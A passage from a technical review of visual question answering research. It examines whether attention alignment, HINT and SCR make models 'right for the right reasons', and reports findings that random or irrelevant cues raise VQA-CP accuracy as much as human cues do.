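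Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object mainly to the experiment with substituted weights. Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, so the experiment doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one of several possible explanations of a prediction, so an alternative doesn't make the original false.

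To make a fairer test, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. The imitators could do this, but their weights usually differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. They then used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with an imitator's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

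Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggest checking whether a model needs attention at all. When they fixed the weights to be uniform on two news datasets, scores fell by less than one point. They excluded those datasets because attention can't explain much if the model does equally well without it. Lu and colleagues ran much the same test when they retrained HieCoAtt with uniform weights, which lowered its score by less than two points.

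The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and they warn against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. The 0.10 result for UpDn is the kind of evidence they accept, so their reply does little to defend attention alignment, though it does support testing each model individually.

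Later work on other tasks supports the same conclusion. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) intervened on the inputs of a fake-speech detector to test its attention. Attention correlated with the measured effects at 0.62 under one test condition and at −0.28, which was not statistically significant, under another. The attention maps were equally stable in both conditions, so the maps alone did not reveal the difference.

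## 2019: training the answer's sensitivity to image regions (HINT and SCR)

Attention alignment changes where UpDn attends, but the layers after the attention step can still produce the same answer. Two methods from 2019 instead train gradient sensitivity, which also depends on those layers. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) makes the correct answer's score more sensitive to the regions people marked than to other regions. Self-critical reasoning (SCR), which Wu and Mooney introduced later that year, also penalises wrong answers that depend on the same regions. On VQA-CP, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy by seven points and SCR by almost ten. Both papers present their method as a way to make models "right for the right reasons".

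### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gave this approach its name. The paper defines a model as accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and as right for the right reasons only if its learned rules also generalise well and agree with expert knowledge. One of its examples is a hospital model that learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. Patients with asthma had done better in the training data because they received better care, so the rule fitted the data but would have been dangerous to act on.

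To discourage such rules, an expert marks the input features that should not affect the answer. Training then minimises

L = L_answer + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)²,

along with a standard penalty on large parameters. Here x_nd is feature d of training example n, A_nd is 1 if the expert marked that feature and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k. The second term grows when the model's output is sensitive to a marked feature.

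Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients for relevant features. They decided against it because a model that is far from changing its answer should often have small gradients even for relevant features, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With a penalty on sensitivity to the square, the network scored about 96% in the test, the same as it does on digits without squares. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network relied on, because the test score doesn't depend on any measurement of gradients.

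Later results are more modest. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square or a colour cast that usually went with one type of clothing. Losses that constrain gradients raised the importance attributed to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points.

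Ross and colleagues state that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully, a condition their method depends on. The grey square was part of the image, so an expert could mark it and the loss could penalise it directly. VQA adds a further difficulty because a language prior comes from the wording of the question. HINT and SCR compare image regions with each other and don't penalise sensitivity to the question, so they can only weaken the prior indirectly.

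"Reasons" also has a narrower meaning in the VQA papers than it does for Ross and colleagues, who require the model's rule itself to be right. Wu and Mooney want a system to base its answer on the regions that a person considers important. A model that judged whether bananas are ripe from their size could meet that standard by using the banana region, even though its rule is wrong.

### How HINT works

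HINT takes a trained UpDn model and fine-tunes it by comparing two scores for each region. The first comes from the human attention map. If E_in is the average value of the map inside the region's box and E_out is the average outside it, the region's human score is

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out).

If the map averages 0.4 inside the bananas' box and 0.1 outside, the bananas score 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A region that people sharpened as much as the rest of the photograph scores 0.5.

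The second score is the region's importance to the network,

g_r = Σᵢ ∂o/∂v_ri,

where o is the score of the correct answer and v_ri is the i-th of the region's 2,048 features. HINT uses the correct answer even when the model prefers another one, because people marked no regions for wrong answers, and Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the image contains no evidence for them anyway.

Adding up a region's gradients loses information because positive and negative values cancel. If the answer's score has a gradient of 3 with respect to one of the region's features, −3 with respect to another, and 0 for the rest, the region's calculated importance is zero, although the answer depends on it strongly.

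Human scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients can have any size, so HINT compares only the two rankings. It finds every pair of regions that people and the network rank in opposite orders, and adds up the gaps between their importances:

L_rank = Σ |g_r′ − g_r|, over all pairs where people rank r above r′ but the network ranks r′ above r.

The full loss is L_rank + λ · L_answer, with λ = 10. Selvaraju and colleagues found that they needed the answer loss to keep training stable.

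Take the photograph of green bananas in a crate again, with invented scores:

| Region | Human score s | Importance g |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Crate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Price sign | 0.2 | 0.2 |

People rank the bananas first, but the network gives them the lowest importance. The bananas-crate pair adds 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the loss, and the bananas-sign pair adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The crate and the sign are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing and L_rank = 0.4. Because the bananas are in both misordered pairs, the loss pushes their importance up twice as hard as it pushes the crate's or the sign's down.

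The loss depends only on the order of the human scores, so it would still be 0.4 if they had been 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. UpDn's 36 regions form 630 pairs, many of which presumably consist of two background regions that hardly anyone sharpened.

Minimising this loss requires second-order gradients. Training differentiates the loss with respect to each network parameter θ, and this loss already contains a derivative, g, so training must compute ∂²o/∂θ∂v.

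The earlier Model A shows why this helps. The importance of the bananas in that model is 0.8m, where m = 0.2 multiplies the pooled greenness. Differentiating again with respect to m gives 0.8, so a loss on importance can change m, which attention alignment cannot do.

It is less clear that HINT would change m in the right direction. Model A already ranks the bananas first, so its ranking loss is zero and only the answer loss could turn it into Model B. The ranking loss also shrinks when the answer becomes less sensitive to every region. Dividing all the importances in the table by ten reduces the loss from 0.4 to 0.04, and a model that ignores the image has a ranking loss of zero. The answer loss has to keep the answer sensitive to the image, but it may do so only weakly on training data where the language prior is usually right.

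### What HINT changed

On VQA-CP, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. Attention alignment using the same few human maps and the same ranking loss had not helped. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that aligning gradients with human maps helps ensure that the model is right for the right reasons.

This comparison supports training gradients instead of attention weights. But both methods used the human maps, so it can't show whether the gain depends on which regions people marked. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily as they added more maps, and took this as a sign that further annotation would help. That is somewhat better evidence for the value of the maps, but each additional map also adds a question on which the model trains with the HINT loss, and this extra training might have raised accuracy by itself.

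The result was sensitive to λ. In an earlier version of the paper, HINT scored 47.7% on VQA-CP with λ = 10, but 42.0% with λ = 1 and 40.0% with λ = 100. The number of regions the ranking loss covered mattered less, provided it wasn't too small. The score rose from 41.44% with 5 regions to 47.15% with 20, but only to 47.7% with all 36.

On VQA v2, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.85% to 63.38%. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, note that this figure comes from fine-tuning on the whole training set, including questions without human maps. Attention alignment had gained nearly as much on the same test, so most of the half-point gain probably has little to do with gradients. In the earlier version, HINT scored 62.35%, half a point below UpDn. (The lower scores that Wu and Mooney list for attention alignment match that version too.)

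Selvaraju and colleagues then checked whether the network's importances matched human judgements on new images, for both VQA and image captioning. Captioning has no human attention maps, so they used the outlines of objects mentioned in the caption. The VQA-CP and captioning rows below come from the earlier version of the paper, and the VQA v2 row comes from the published version.

| Training data | Rank correlation with human annotations | Performance on the task |
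|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 0.007 → 0.06 | 39.49% → 47.7% |
| VQA v2 | −0.09 → 0.18 | 62.85% → 63.38% |
| Captioning, with changed object combinations | 0.008 → 0.17 | no change |

The match improved each time, so the models learned something about relevance that carried over to new images. But on VQA-CP, where accuracy rose by eight points, the correlation remained close to zero. The match improved more on VQA v2 and in captioning, where performance changed little or not at all. A smaller accuracy gain is to be expected on VQA v2, because models can do well on its test by relying on the language prior. But the captioning test had new combinations of objects, so better use of the image should have helped. Selvaraju and colleagues rightly argue that the unchanged captioning score doesn't mean the model is unchanged, but the score does suggest that heat maps can improve without the output getting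 better.

The evidence about trust comes from studies in which people compared a heat map from the original model with one from the model trained with HINT. In the captioning study, 42 crowd workers looked at 1,000 pairs and rated which model seemed more reasonable. They preferred HINT in 49.9% of cases and the original in 33.1%. In the VQA study the figures were 31% and 16.5%, so about half of the judgements favoured neither model.

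The researchers showed heat maps only for the correct answer or caption, regardless of what the model would have produced, to separate the quality of the maps from the accuracy of the models. The ratings therefore measure how plausible the maps are, and are weak evidence of whether people should trust the model's answers.

### Wrong answers that depend on the right object

HINT trains only the correct answer's sensitivity to image regions. Wu and Mooney found that wrong answers are often sensitive to the same object as the correct one. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a man eating a banana and the question is "What is the man eating?" UpDn answers "hot dog", which is a much more common answer than "banana" in the training data, and the region that most affects this wrong answer is the banana. The correct answer is also sensitive to the banana, so checking only the correct answer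 would not reveal the problem.

SCR starts by choosing up to six detected objects that are likely to be relevant, called the influential set I. Wu and Mooney built these sets in three ways. The first took the six objects with the highest human scores in VQA-HAT, using HINT's formula. The second used VQA-X, a dataset of people's written explanations of why an answer is correct, which covers about 5% of the questions in VQA-CP. A program extracted the nouns from each explanation and picked the detected objects whose names were closest in meaning. The third did the same with nouns from the question and answer, so it needed no human explanations.

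Let S(a, v) be the sensitivity of answer a to object v, again the sum of the gradients over the object's features, and let a* be the correct answer. The first part of the training uses an influence-strengthening loss,

L_infl = min over v in I of Σ over u outside I of max(S(a*, u) − S(a*, v), 0).

For each object in the set, the loss adds up how far objects outside the set exceed it in importance, then takes the smallest total. The loss is zero if at least one object in the set is at least as important as every object outside it.

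With the importances from the HINT example, an influential set that contains only the bananas gives a loss of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, the same as HINT. If the set contains the bananas and the crate, the loss is zero, because the crate's 0.4 already exceeds the sign's 0.2. The correct answer can then still depend mostly on the crate. Wu and Mooney accept this because their sets are noisy, and they assume only that each set contains the most relevant object. They also think the model does not need to reproduce the exact human ranking.

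The second part of the training deals with wrong answers. The key object k is the member of I to which the correct answer is most sensitive. B contains up to five answers that the model scores above the correct one. The self-critical loss is

L_crit = Σ over a in B of w(a) · (S(a, k) − S(a*, k)).

The weight w(a) is the distance in meaning between the wrong answer and the correct one, measured with word vectors, so "cattle" gets a much smaller penalty than "hot dog" when the answer is "cow". If "hot dog" has a sensitivity of 0.5 to the banana, "banana" has a sensitivity of 0.3, and the weight is 0.6 (invented numbers), the loss is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Unlike L_infl, this loss can fall below zero, so it keeps pushing the two sensitivities apart until the model scores the correct answer higher and "hot dog" drops out of B.

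Wu and Mooney first train UpDn normally, then fine-tune it with the answer loss and L_infl, and finally add L_crit. They limit B to five answers because the correct answer is usually among the trained model's top five. Always picking the best of those five would score 80.4% on VQA-CP. The prior seems to lower the correct answer's rank within the top five more often than it pushes that answer out.

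A reviewer of Wu and Mooney's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, objected that the loss makes little sense for a question such as "What color is the person's shirt?", because a model has to use the shirt to reject wrong colours as well as to find the right one. The reviewer was satisfied with the reply and raised the paper's score, but part of the problem remains. Sensitivity has a sign, so a model can satisfy the loss if a greener shirt raises the score for "green" and lowers it for "red". But 2,048 features are added into a single number, so proper use of colour may not show up this way. Another reviewer pointed out that SCR assumes a question depends on one prominent object, which is often false.

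To measure whether SCR worked as intended, Wu and Mooney defined the false sensitivity rate as the share of all test questions on which the model gives a wrong answer that is more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer is. The rate fell from 35.5% for UpDn to 20.4% for SCR with VQA-HAT cues, 19.6% with VQA-X and 22.6% with nouns from the question and answer.

Part of this drop follows automatically from higher accuracy, because a question the model answers correctly can't count as false sensitivity. But the rate also fell among errors. If we treat accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly, UpDn got about 60% wrong, and 59% of those errors involved false sensitivity. After training with VQA-HAT, the model got about 51% wrong, and 40% of those errors involved false sensitivity. However, training with L_crit directly reduces the gap that the rate is based on, so a lower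 rate doesn't independently show that the model uses the key object better.

### Where the accuracy came from

The table gives the scores that Wu and Mooney report for SCR, each the mean of three training runs on VQA-CP.

| Cues | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 39.7% | 42.7% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
| VQA-HAT | 49.17% | 71.55% | 10.72% | 47.49% | 62.2% |
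| VQA-X | 49.45% | 72.36% | 10.93% | 48.02% | 62.2% |
| Question and answer nouns | 48.47% | 70.41% | 10.42% | 47.29% | 62.3% |

Almost all of the gain comes from yes/no questions. Judging from how the scores combine, these make up roughly 30% of the test. Their accuracy rose by about 29 points with VQA-HAT, which accounts for around nine-tenths of the overall improvement. Accuracy fell on number questions and rose by one or two points on the rest. Wu and Mooney say that counting requires a model to consider all the objects together, while SCR strengthens only one.

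HINT shows a similar pattern. In the earlier version of the paper, accuracy rose from 45.21% to 70.04% on yes/no questions but fell from 11.96% to 10.68% on number questions. On the remaining questions it rose from 42.98% to 46.31%, a somewhat larger gain than with SCR, though from a lower starting point.

Shrestha and colleagues point out that "no" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set and less common in the test set. UpDn's 42.7% accuracy on yes/no questions is worse than guessing, presumably because it has learned to favour "no". The large yes/no gain is to be expected if training weakened this preference, whether or not the model also learned to use the image. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend more clearly on the image, fell slightly.

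Wu and Mooney write that SCR at least does not hurt performance on VQA v2, where answer frequencies stay the same between training and testing, but their figures show a loss of 1.2 to 1.3 points. A model that relies less on the prior should lose some accuracy on a test where the prior helps, so the loss isn't necessarily a failure. But if the model had also become better at using the image, that should have made up for some of the loss.

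They compared different weights for the two losses on the VQA-CP test data. With VQA-X, L_infl alone scored between 46.6% and 47.8%, and adding L_crit raised this to between 48.7% and 49.5%. Choosing the best settings on the test set probably raised SCR's reported score a little, but even the worst setting scored almost seven points above UpDn. For cases where the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, Ross and colleagues had suggested increasing the penalty until it is about as large as the answer loss, which avoids choosing weights on the test set.

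The gains haven't carried over to every test with changed answer frequencies. Reich and Schultz later ran both methods on a re-split of GQA, a dataset whose questions come from templates and refer to annotated objects. With ordinary detected features, UpDn scored 43.18% on the OOD test, SCR 42.89% and HINT 41.77%. When they added missing information about relevant objects to the training input, and took the cues from objects that matched in content as well as position, both methods beat UpDn by a little over one point. As with attention alignment, the cues helped once the input contained the relevant objects, but the gain was much smaller than the seven to ten points on VQA-CP.

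### Human maps, written explanations and nouns

The three cue sources gave very similar results. The difference between 49.17% with VQA-HAT and 49.45% with VQA-X is small enough to come from chance, and the paper gives no error bars. Using nouns from the question and answer gave 48.47%, which is less than a point below either human source and higher than HINT's result with human maps.

The noun-based sets contained on average 54.3% of the objects in the VQA-HAT sets and 57.1% of those in the VQA-X sets. Missing the rest of these human-identified objects reduced the model's gain by about a tenth.

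Wu and Mooney present this as an advantage of SCR because it reduces the need for expensive annotation. Their conclusion is reasonable if the nouns identify the relevant objects well enough. For "What is the man eating?", the words "man" and "banana" name the right parts of the photograph. The comparison may also favour the nouns because they are available for the whole training set, whereas written explanations cover only about 5% of the questions. The greater number of noun cues could make up for their lower quality.

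But the result already suggested that the gain might not depend much on human judgements of relevance. Varying the size of the influential set gave similar evidence. Accuracy stayed between 48.3% and 49.2% as the set went from four objects to ten, more than a quarter of the 36 that UpDn receives. If the training worked by teaching the model which objects matter, one might expect the larger sets to lower accuracy more.

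None of these experiments used deliberately wrong cues. Wu and Mooney also tested SCR on artificial points from two clusters that differed only in horizontal position and whose relative frequencies changed between training and test. When they marked the horizontal coordinate as important, the decision boundary moved closer to the correct place. They did not report the result of marking the vertical coordinate instead. Shrestha and colleagues ran the equivalent test for VQA in 2020, training HINT and SCR with random and irrelevant regions.

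## 2020: random and irrelevant regions raise the score as much

Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT and SCR raise accuracy by the same amount when the marked regions are wrong. The gain should have shrunk if it came from people marking the right regions.

### The random-cue control

They trained UpDn normally for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fine-tuned it with HINT or SCR. HINT used the questions with human attention maps, about 9% of VQA-CP, and SCR used the questions with written explanations. They repeated the fine-tuning on the same questions with four kinds of cue:

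- **Human cues** are the relevance scores s that the original methods use.
- **Irrelevant cues** are 1 − s, which reverses the order of the regions.
- **Fixed random cues** are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one for each region, and kept throughout training.
- **Variable random cues** are drawn again in every epoch.

In the earlier example, the human scores for the bananas, the crate and the price sign were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The irrelevant cues are therefore 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so HINT trains the score of "green" to be most sensitive to the price sign. With variable random cues, the favoured region keeps changing, so the model can't learn anything consistent about relevance from them.

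The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP test, averaged over five training runs.

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Fixed random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Variable random | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Training the model to rely on an irrelevant region, such as the price sign, helped as much as training it to rely on the bananas. The scores with human cues are close to the published ones (46.73% for HINT and 49.45% for SCR), so errors in reimplementing either method are unlikely to explain the result.

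### Why a random ranking has any effect

HINT's loss suggests why random cues can change a model at all. (The following derivation comes from the formula and isn't in the paper.) The loss adds the gap in importance, |g_r − g_r′|, for every pair of regions in the wrong order. Reversing the cues makes every correct pair wrong and every wrong pair correct, so

L_rank(s) + L_rank(1 − s) = Σ |g_r − g_r′|, over all pairs.

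With importances of 0.1 for the bananas, 0.4 for the crate and 0.2 for the sign, the loss is 0.4 under the human ranking. Under the reversed ranking, only the crate and the sign are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.2. The two losses add up to 0.6, the sum of the three pairwise differences in importance.

A random ranking puts each pair in the wrong order half the time, so its expected loss is half the total, or 0.3. Variable random cues therefore penalise any difference in importance between regions. The model can reduce this loss by making the answer equally sensitive to every region, or less sensitive to all of them.

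Human cues impose much the same penalty at first. Before fine-tuning, the rank correlation between UpDn's importances and the human scores was 0.011, so UpDn also ordered roughly half the pairs differently from the human ranking.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that both methods work by regularisation, meaning additions to training that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that HINT and SCR disturb the trained model enough to make it lose its language prior, largely regardless of which regions the cues favour.

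### How alike the resulting models are

To check whether the small differences between cues could be real, they drew 5,000 non-overlapping subsets of test questions and averaged the accuracy on each subset over the five runs. They then compared the 5,000 values for each pair of models using Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. The p-value was at least 0.3 for every comparison between two kinds of cue and rounded to zero for every comparison with UpDn.

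A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally accurate. To show that, one would choose a margin in advance and test whether the difference lies within it. Welch's test also treats the two sets of values as independent, although the models answered the same questions, so variation in the difficulty of the subsets counts as noise and can hide a small difference.

But this hardly affects the main result, because the largest gap between human cues and any other kind is 0.2 points. Even if that gap were real, it would be about one fortieth of HINT's 8.1-point gain.

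The researchers also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. HINT with human cues matched the other HINT versions on 89.7% to 91.9% of questions, and UpDn on 83.6%. The figures for SCR are similar. Shrestha and colleagues take this as a sign that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways.

However, the two HINT models with random cues agreed with each other on 96.9% of questions. This suggests that the human cues did affect which questions the model got right, but that the gains and losses cancelled out. The scores by answer type support this. (Variable random cues are not in the table because their scores were within 0.2 points of those for fixed random cues.)

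| | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 67.2% | 13.5% | 47.1% |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human cues | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |

Compared with random cues, human cues made SCR 4.4 points worse on yes/no questions and 2.9 points better on "other" questions. A model is much less likely to get an "other" question right by guessing, so the 2.9-point gain is probably the best sign in the accuracy figures that the human cues contained something useful. But SCR with human cues beat plain UpDn by only 0.8 points on those questions.

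### Lower accuracy where the prior still works

If HINT and SCR make a model rely less on the prior, they should reduce its accuracy on questions where the prior is still right, such as those it was trained on. UpDn scored 84.0% on its VQA-CP training questions. After fine-tuning, this fell to 71.2–73.9% for the HINT models and 69.6–75.9% for the SCR models.

Accuracy also fell on VQA v2, where the training and validation questions have the same answer frequencies. UpDn scored 64.4% on the validation questions, and both methods scored 61.3% with human cues. The other versions scored between 59.1% and 61.5%.

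HINT's published gain of half a point on VQA v2 doesn't contradict this, because it came from fine-tuning on the whole training set. When Shrestha and colleagues did the same, they also found small improvements. When they used only the questions with cues, as in the VQA-CP experiments, accuracy fell steadily during training.

The large published gain on VQA-CP and the small one on VQA v2 therefore came from different procedures. On VQA-CP, the model trained on a small share of the questions and could lose the prior. On VQA v2, it also trained on the rest of the training set, which kept reinforcing the prior.

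HINT did somewhat better on VQA v2 with human cues, scoring 61.3%, compared with 60.3% with irrelevant cues and about 59.5% with random ones. The paper reports no significance test for these differences. SCR did as well with random cues as with human ones.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that really used the image would improve on both the training and the test questions. This is too strong. UpDn's 84.0% is on questions it was trained on, and presumably includes many memorised answers. A model could rely more on the image and still score lower on those questions, because it had lost the memorised answers and some of the prior. New questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set would be a better check than the training questions.

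### Training every answer towards zero

If forgetting the prior is enough to raise the score, a method that uses no image regions at all should also work. Shrestha and colleagues tried adding a penalty on every answer score above zero:

L = BCE(p, t) + λ · BCE(p, 0).

Here p is the model's list of answer scores and t is the list of target scores from people's answers. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual answer loss, which treats each candidate answer as a separate prediction. The second term penalises the model whether its answer is right or wrong. The main text sets the weight λ to 1, but the appendix gives it as 2.

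UpDn scored 48.9% on VQA-CP after fine-tuning with this loss on a fixed 1% of the training data. It scored 48.5% when the 1% changed every epoch, and 48.2% when the researchers used all the data. These scores match those of HINT and come close to SCR's 49.1%. The 1% version scored 62.6% on VQA v2, keeping more of its accuracy there than any version of HINT or SCR.

It is not obvious why this works, because the loss has no reason to favour one answer over another. Suppose that a candidate answer has an average target of m over all the questions that look the same to the model. If the model gives that answer a score of p, the average loss is

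−m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p) − λ log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives m(1 − p) = p(1 − m + λ), so the minimum is at

p = m / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the best score is m/2, compared with m under the ordinary loss. If "yellow" has an average target of 0.7 and "green" 0.2, their best scores fall to 0.35 and 0.1. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so "yellow" still scores higher than "green". With λ = 2, the scores shrink to a third and keep their order.

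This is derived from the loss, not proved in the paper, and it assumes a model flexible enough to reach the minimum for every question. Such a model would give the same answers as it would after ordinary training, so the gain must arise during training, before the model reaches the minimum. The fall in training accuracy from 84.0% to 78.0% is consistent with this, because at the minimum the answers to the training questions would also be unchanged.

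An invented example shows how stopping early could help. Suppose the average targets for one type of question are 0.8 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes", so their best scores under the new loss are 0.4 and 0.1. The network produces each score by passing a raw number z through a sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). To halve the scores, z has to fall by 1.79 for "no" but only by 0.81 for "yes".

Early in fine-tuning, the network may apply these shifts to all questions of that type, since changing an answer's overall score is easier than adjusting it for each question. Suppose that for one photograph the original model gave "no" a score of 0.6 and "yes" 0.4. The shifts lower these to 0.20 and 0.23, which changes the answer to "yes". Fitting that question individually would give 0.3 and 0.2, and the answer would go back to "no".

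Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in UpDn, but the training settings are consistent with it. The researchers stopped training at the eighth epoch and made the learning rate (the size of each training step) inversely proportional to the amount of data. With 1% of the data, the model takes a hundredth as many steps per epoch, but each is a hundred times as large. The total possible change is roughly the same, which may be why accuracy stayed between 48.1% and 48.9% for every amount of data they tried.

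Human cues beat random ones on "other" questions, but they hardly beat having no cues. The new loss, which uses no cues, scored 47.8% on these questions with 1% of the data, above HINT with human cues and only 0.2 points below SCR.

### Why forgetting pays on VQA-CP

VQA-CP roughly reverses the frequencies of answers, including "yes" and "no", between training and test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, by Shrestha, Kafle, Kanan and three others, shows how much a method can gain from this reversal without using the image.

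The simplest method in the paper draws a random answer from training questions with the same opening words, with probability proportional to how often that answer occurred. The inverted version makes the probability inversely proportional to that count, so rarer answers are more likely to be chosen.

For example, suppose 90% of the answers to some type of question are "no" in training and 90% are "yes" in the test. The first method answers "yes" 10% of the time and is right in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. The inverted method answers "yes" 90% of the time and is right in 82%.

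The table compares these methods with UpDn and two variants of it. The first column shows results on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, which have the same answer frequencies as the training data. The other columns show results on the VQA-CP test set.

| | Held-out questions | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% |
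| Random, inverted | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| UpDn | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| UpDn without its top answer | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| UpDn with random images | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

The inverted method scores 83.25% on yes/no questions using only the question's opening words and not the image. SCR, which was trained on human explanations, scores about 70%. The inverted method also does well on number questions, partly because it drops answers that were too rare in training, which leaves only 1, 2 and 3.

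The fourth row shows results for a trained UpDn model that always gives its second choice. This is plainly a bad way to answer questions, but it nearly doubles the model's accuracy on yes/no questions and slightly raises its overall score. On the held-out questions, accuracy falls by more than half.

For the last row, the model is also trained on each question paired with a random image, where it has to give a low score to the answer that was correct for the original image. This beats both HINT and SCR by more than six points overall, again without any marked regions. Nearly all of the gain comes from yes/no and number questions, and accuracy on the held-out questions falls by ten points.

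HINT and SCR don't use the answer frequencies explicitly, but weakening a preference for "no" helps on this test for the same reason. It is less clear how they reach 65% to 75% on yes/no questions, because a model with no preference and no information from the image would score about 50%. They may have begun to favour "yes". They may also have kept some ability to use the image, which the preference for "no" had hidden. In that case the fine-tuned model would rely more on the image than UpDn did, but the human cues would not be the reason.

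Choosing settings on the test set makes this problem worse. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used test scores to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. When a method works by forgetting, this means stopping when the model's remaining preferences best match the test's answer frequencies. Wu and Mooney compared SCR's loss weights on the test set, and yes/no accuracy ranged from 62.2% to 72.2% across the settings they tried, while accuracy on "other" questions varied by only about one point.

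Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) found in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* that methods for reducing such biases are highly sensitive to the data used to choose their settings.

The usual check on VQA v2 understates the harm from forgetting. Researchers normally retrain the method on VQA v2 before testing it there, and that dataset has more balanced answers, so avoiding common answers does less harm. For the two random methods, inverting the frequencies lowers accuracy by 13 points on the held-out VQA-CP questions but by only about 4 on VQA v2. The three-point losses that Shrestha and colleagues measured for HINT and SCR on VQA v2 may therefore understate the damage.

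*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends testing the same trained model on both held-out and OOD questions, and focusing on "other" questions. The published gains look much smaller on "other" questions alone. SCR's ten-point improvement shrinks to one or two points.

### A second group repeats the test

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with irrelevant cues in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They left out SCR but tested HINT and CSS-V, a method that trains on additional examples with objects masked and the target answers changed. HINT scored 47.50% on VQA-CP with human cues and 47.20% with the cues inverted. CSS-V scored 57.91% and 58.05%, respectively.

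CSS-V doesn't use HINT's ranking loss but had a similar result, so the way HINT compares regions can't be the only reason human cues brought no benefit.

On VQA v2, HINT scored 63.38% with human cues and 60.33% with inverted ones. The first figure is also HINT's published score from fine-tuning on the whole training set. If the inverted version used only the questions with cues, the gap could come from the amount of data rather than the type of cue. In the five-run comparison by Shrestha and colleagues, which used the same questions for both, the gap was one point.

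Han and colleagues also tested directly whether avoiding the model's most confident answers is enough to raise the score. They updated the model twice on each batch of training examples, first with the correct answers as usual and then with those confident answers removed from the targets. This raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.89% to 42.12%. With LMH, a method that already compensates for common answers during training, accuracy rose from 52.73% to 58.12%, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 56.35% to 43.29%.

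They got a similar result when UpDn's final classifier received only the pooled image vector, not the question. The double update raised this model's accuracy from 33.18% to 39.44%, almost the same as the full UpDn model's. The improvement can't come from breaking a link between question and answer inside the classifier, because the classifier never receives the question. Han and colleagues take the improvement as evidence of "distribution bias", their term for the gap in answer frequencies between training and test.

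### How many correct answers were grounded

Accuracy alone can't show whether the human cues improved visual grounding, so Shrestha and colleagues introduced a score called CPIG, for "correctly predicted but improperly grounded". For each correct answer, they find the region the answer is most sensitive to. The answer counts as properly grounded if this region is among the three that the human annotations rank highest. CPIG is the percentage of correct answers that fail this test, so lower is better.

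| | HINT experiments | SCR experiments |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 71.56% | 81.28% |
| Human cues | 70.24% | 80.22% |
| Irrelevant cues | 79.51% | 84.30% |
| Fixed random cues | 75.22% | 86.67% |
| Variable random cues | 75.90% | 86.81% |
| Training towards zero, 1% of data | 82.48% | 87.82% |

The columns differ even for plain UpDn because the relevant regions come from human attention maps in the first and from written explanations in the second.

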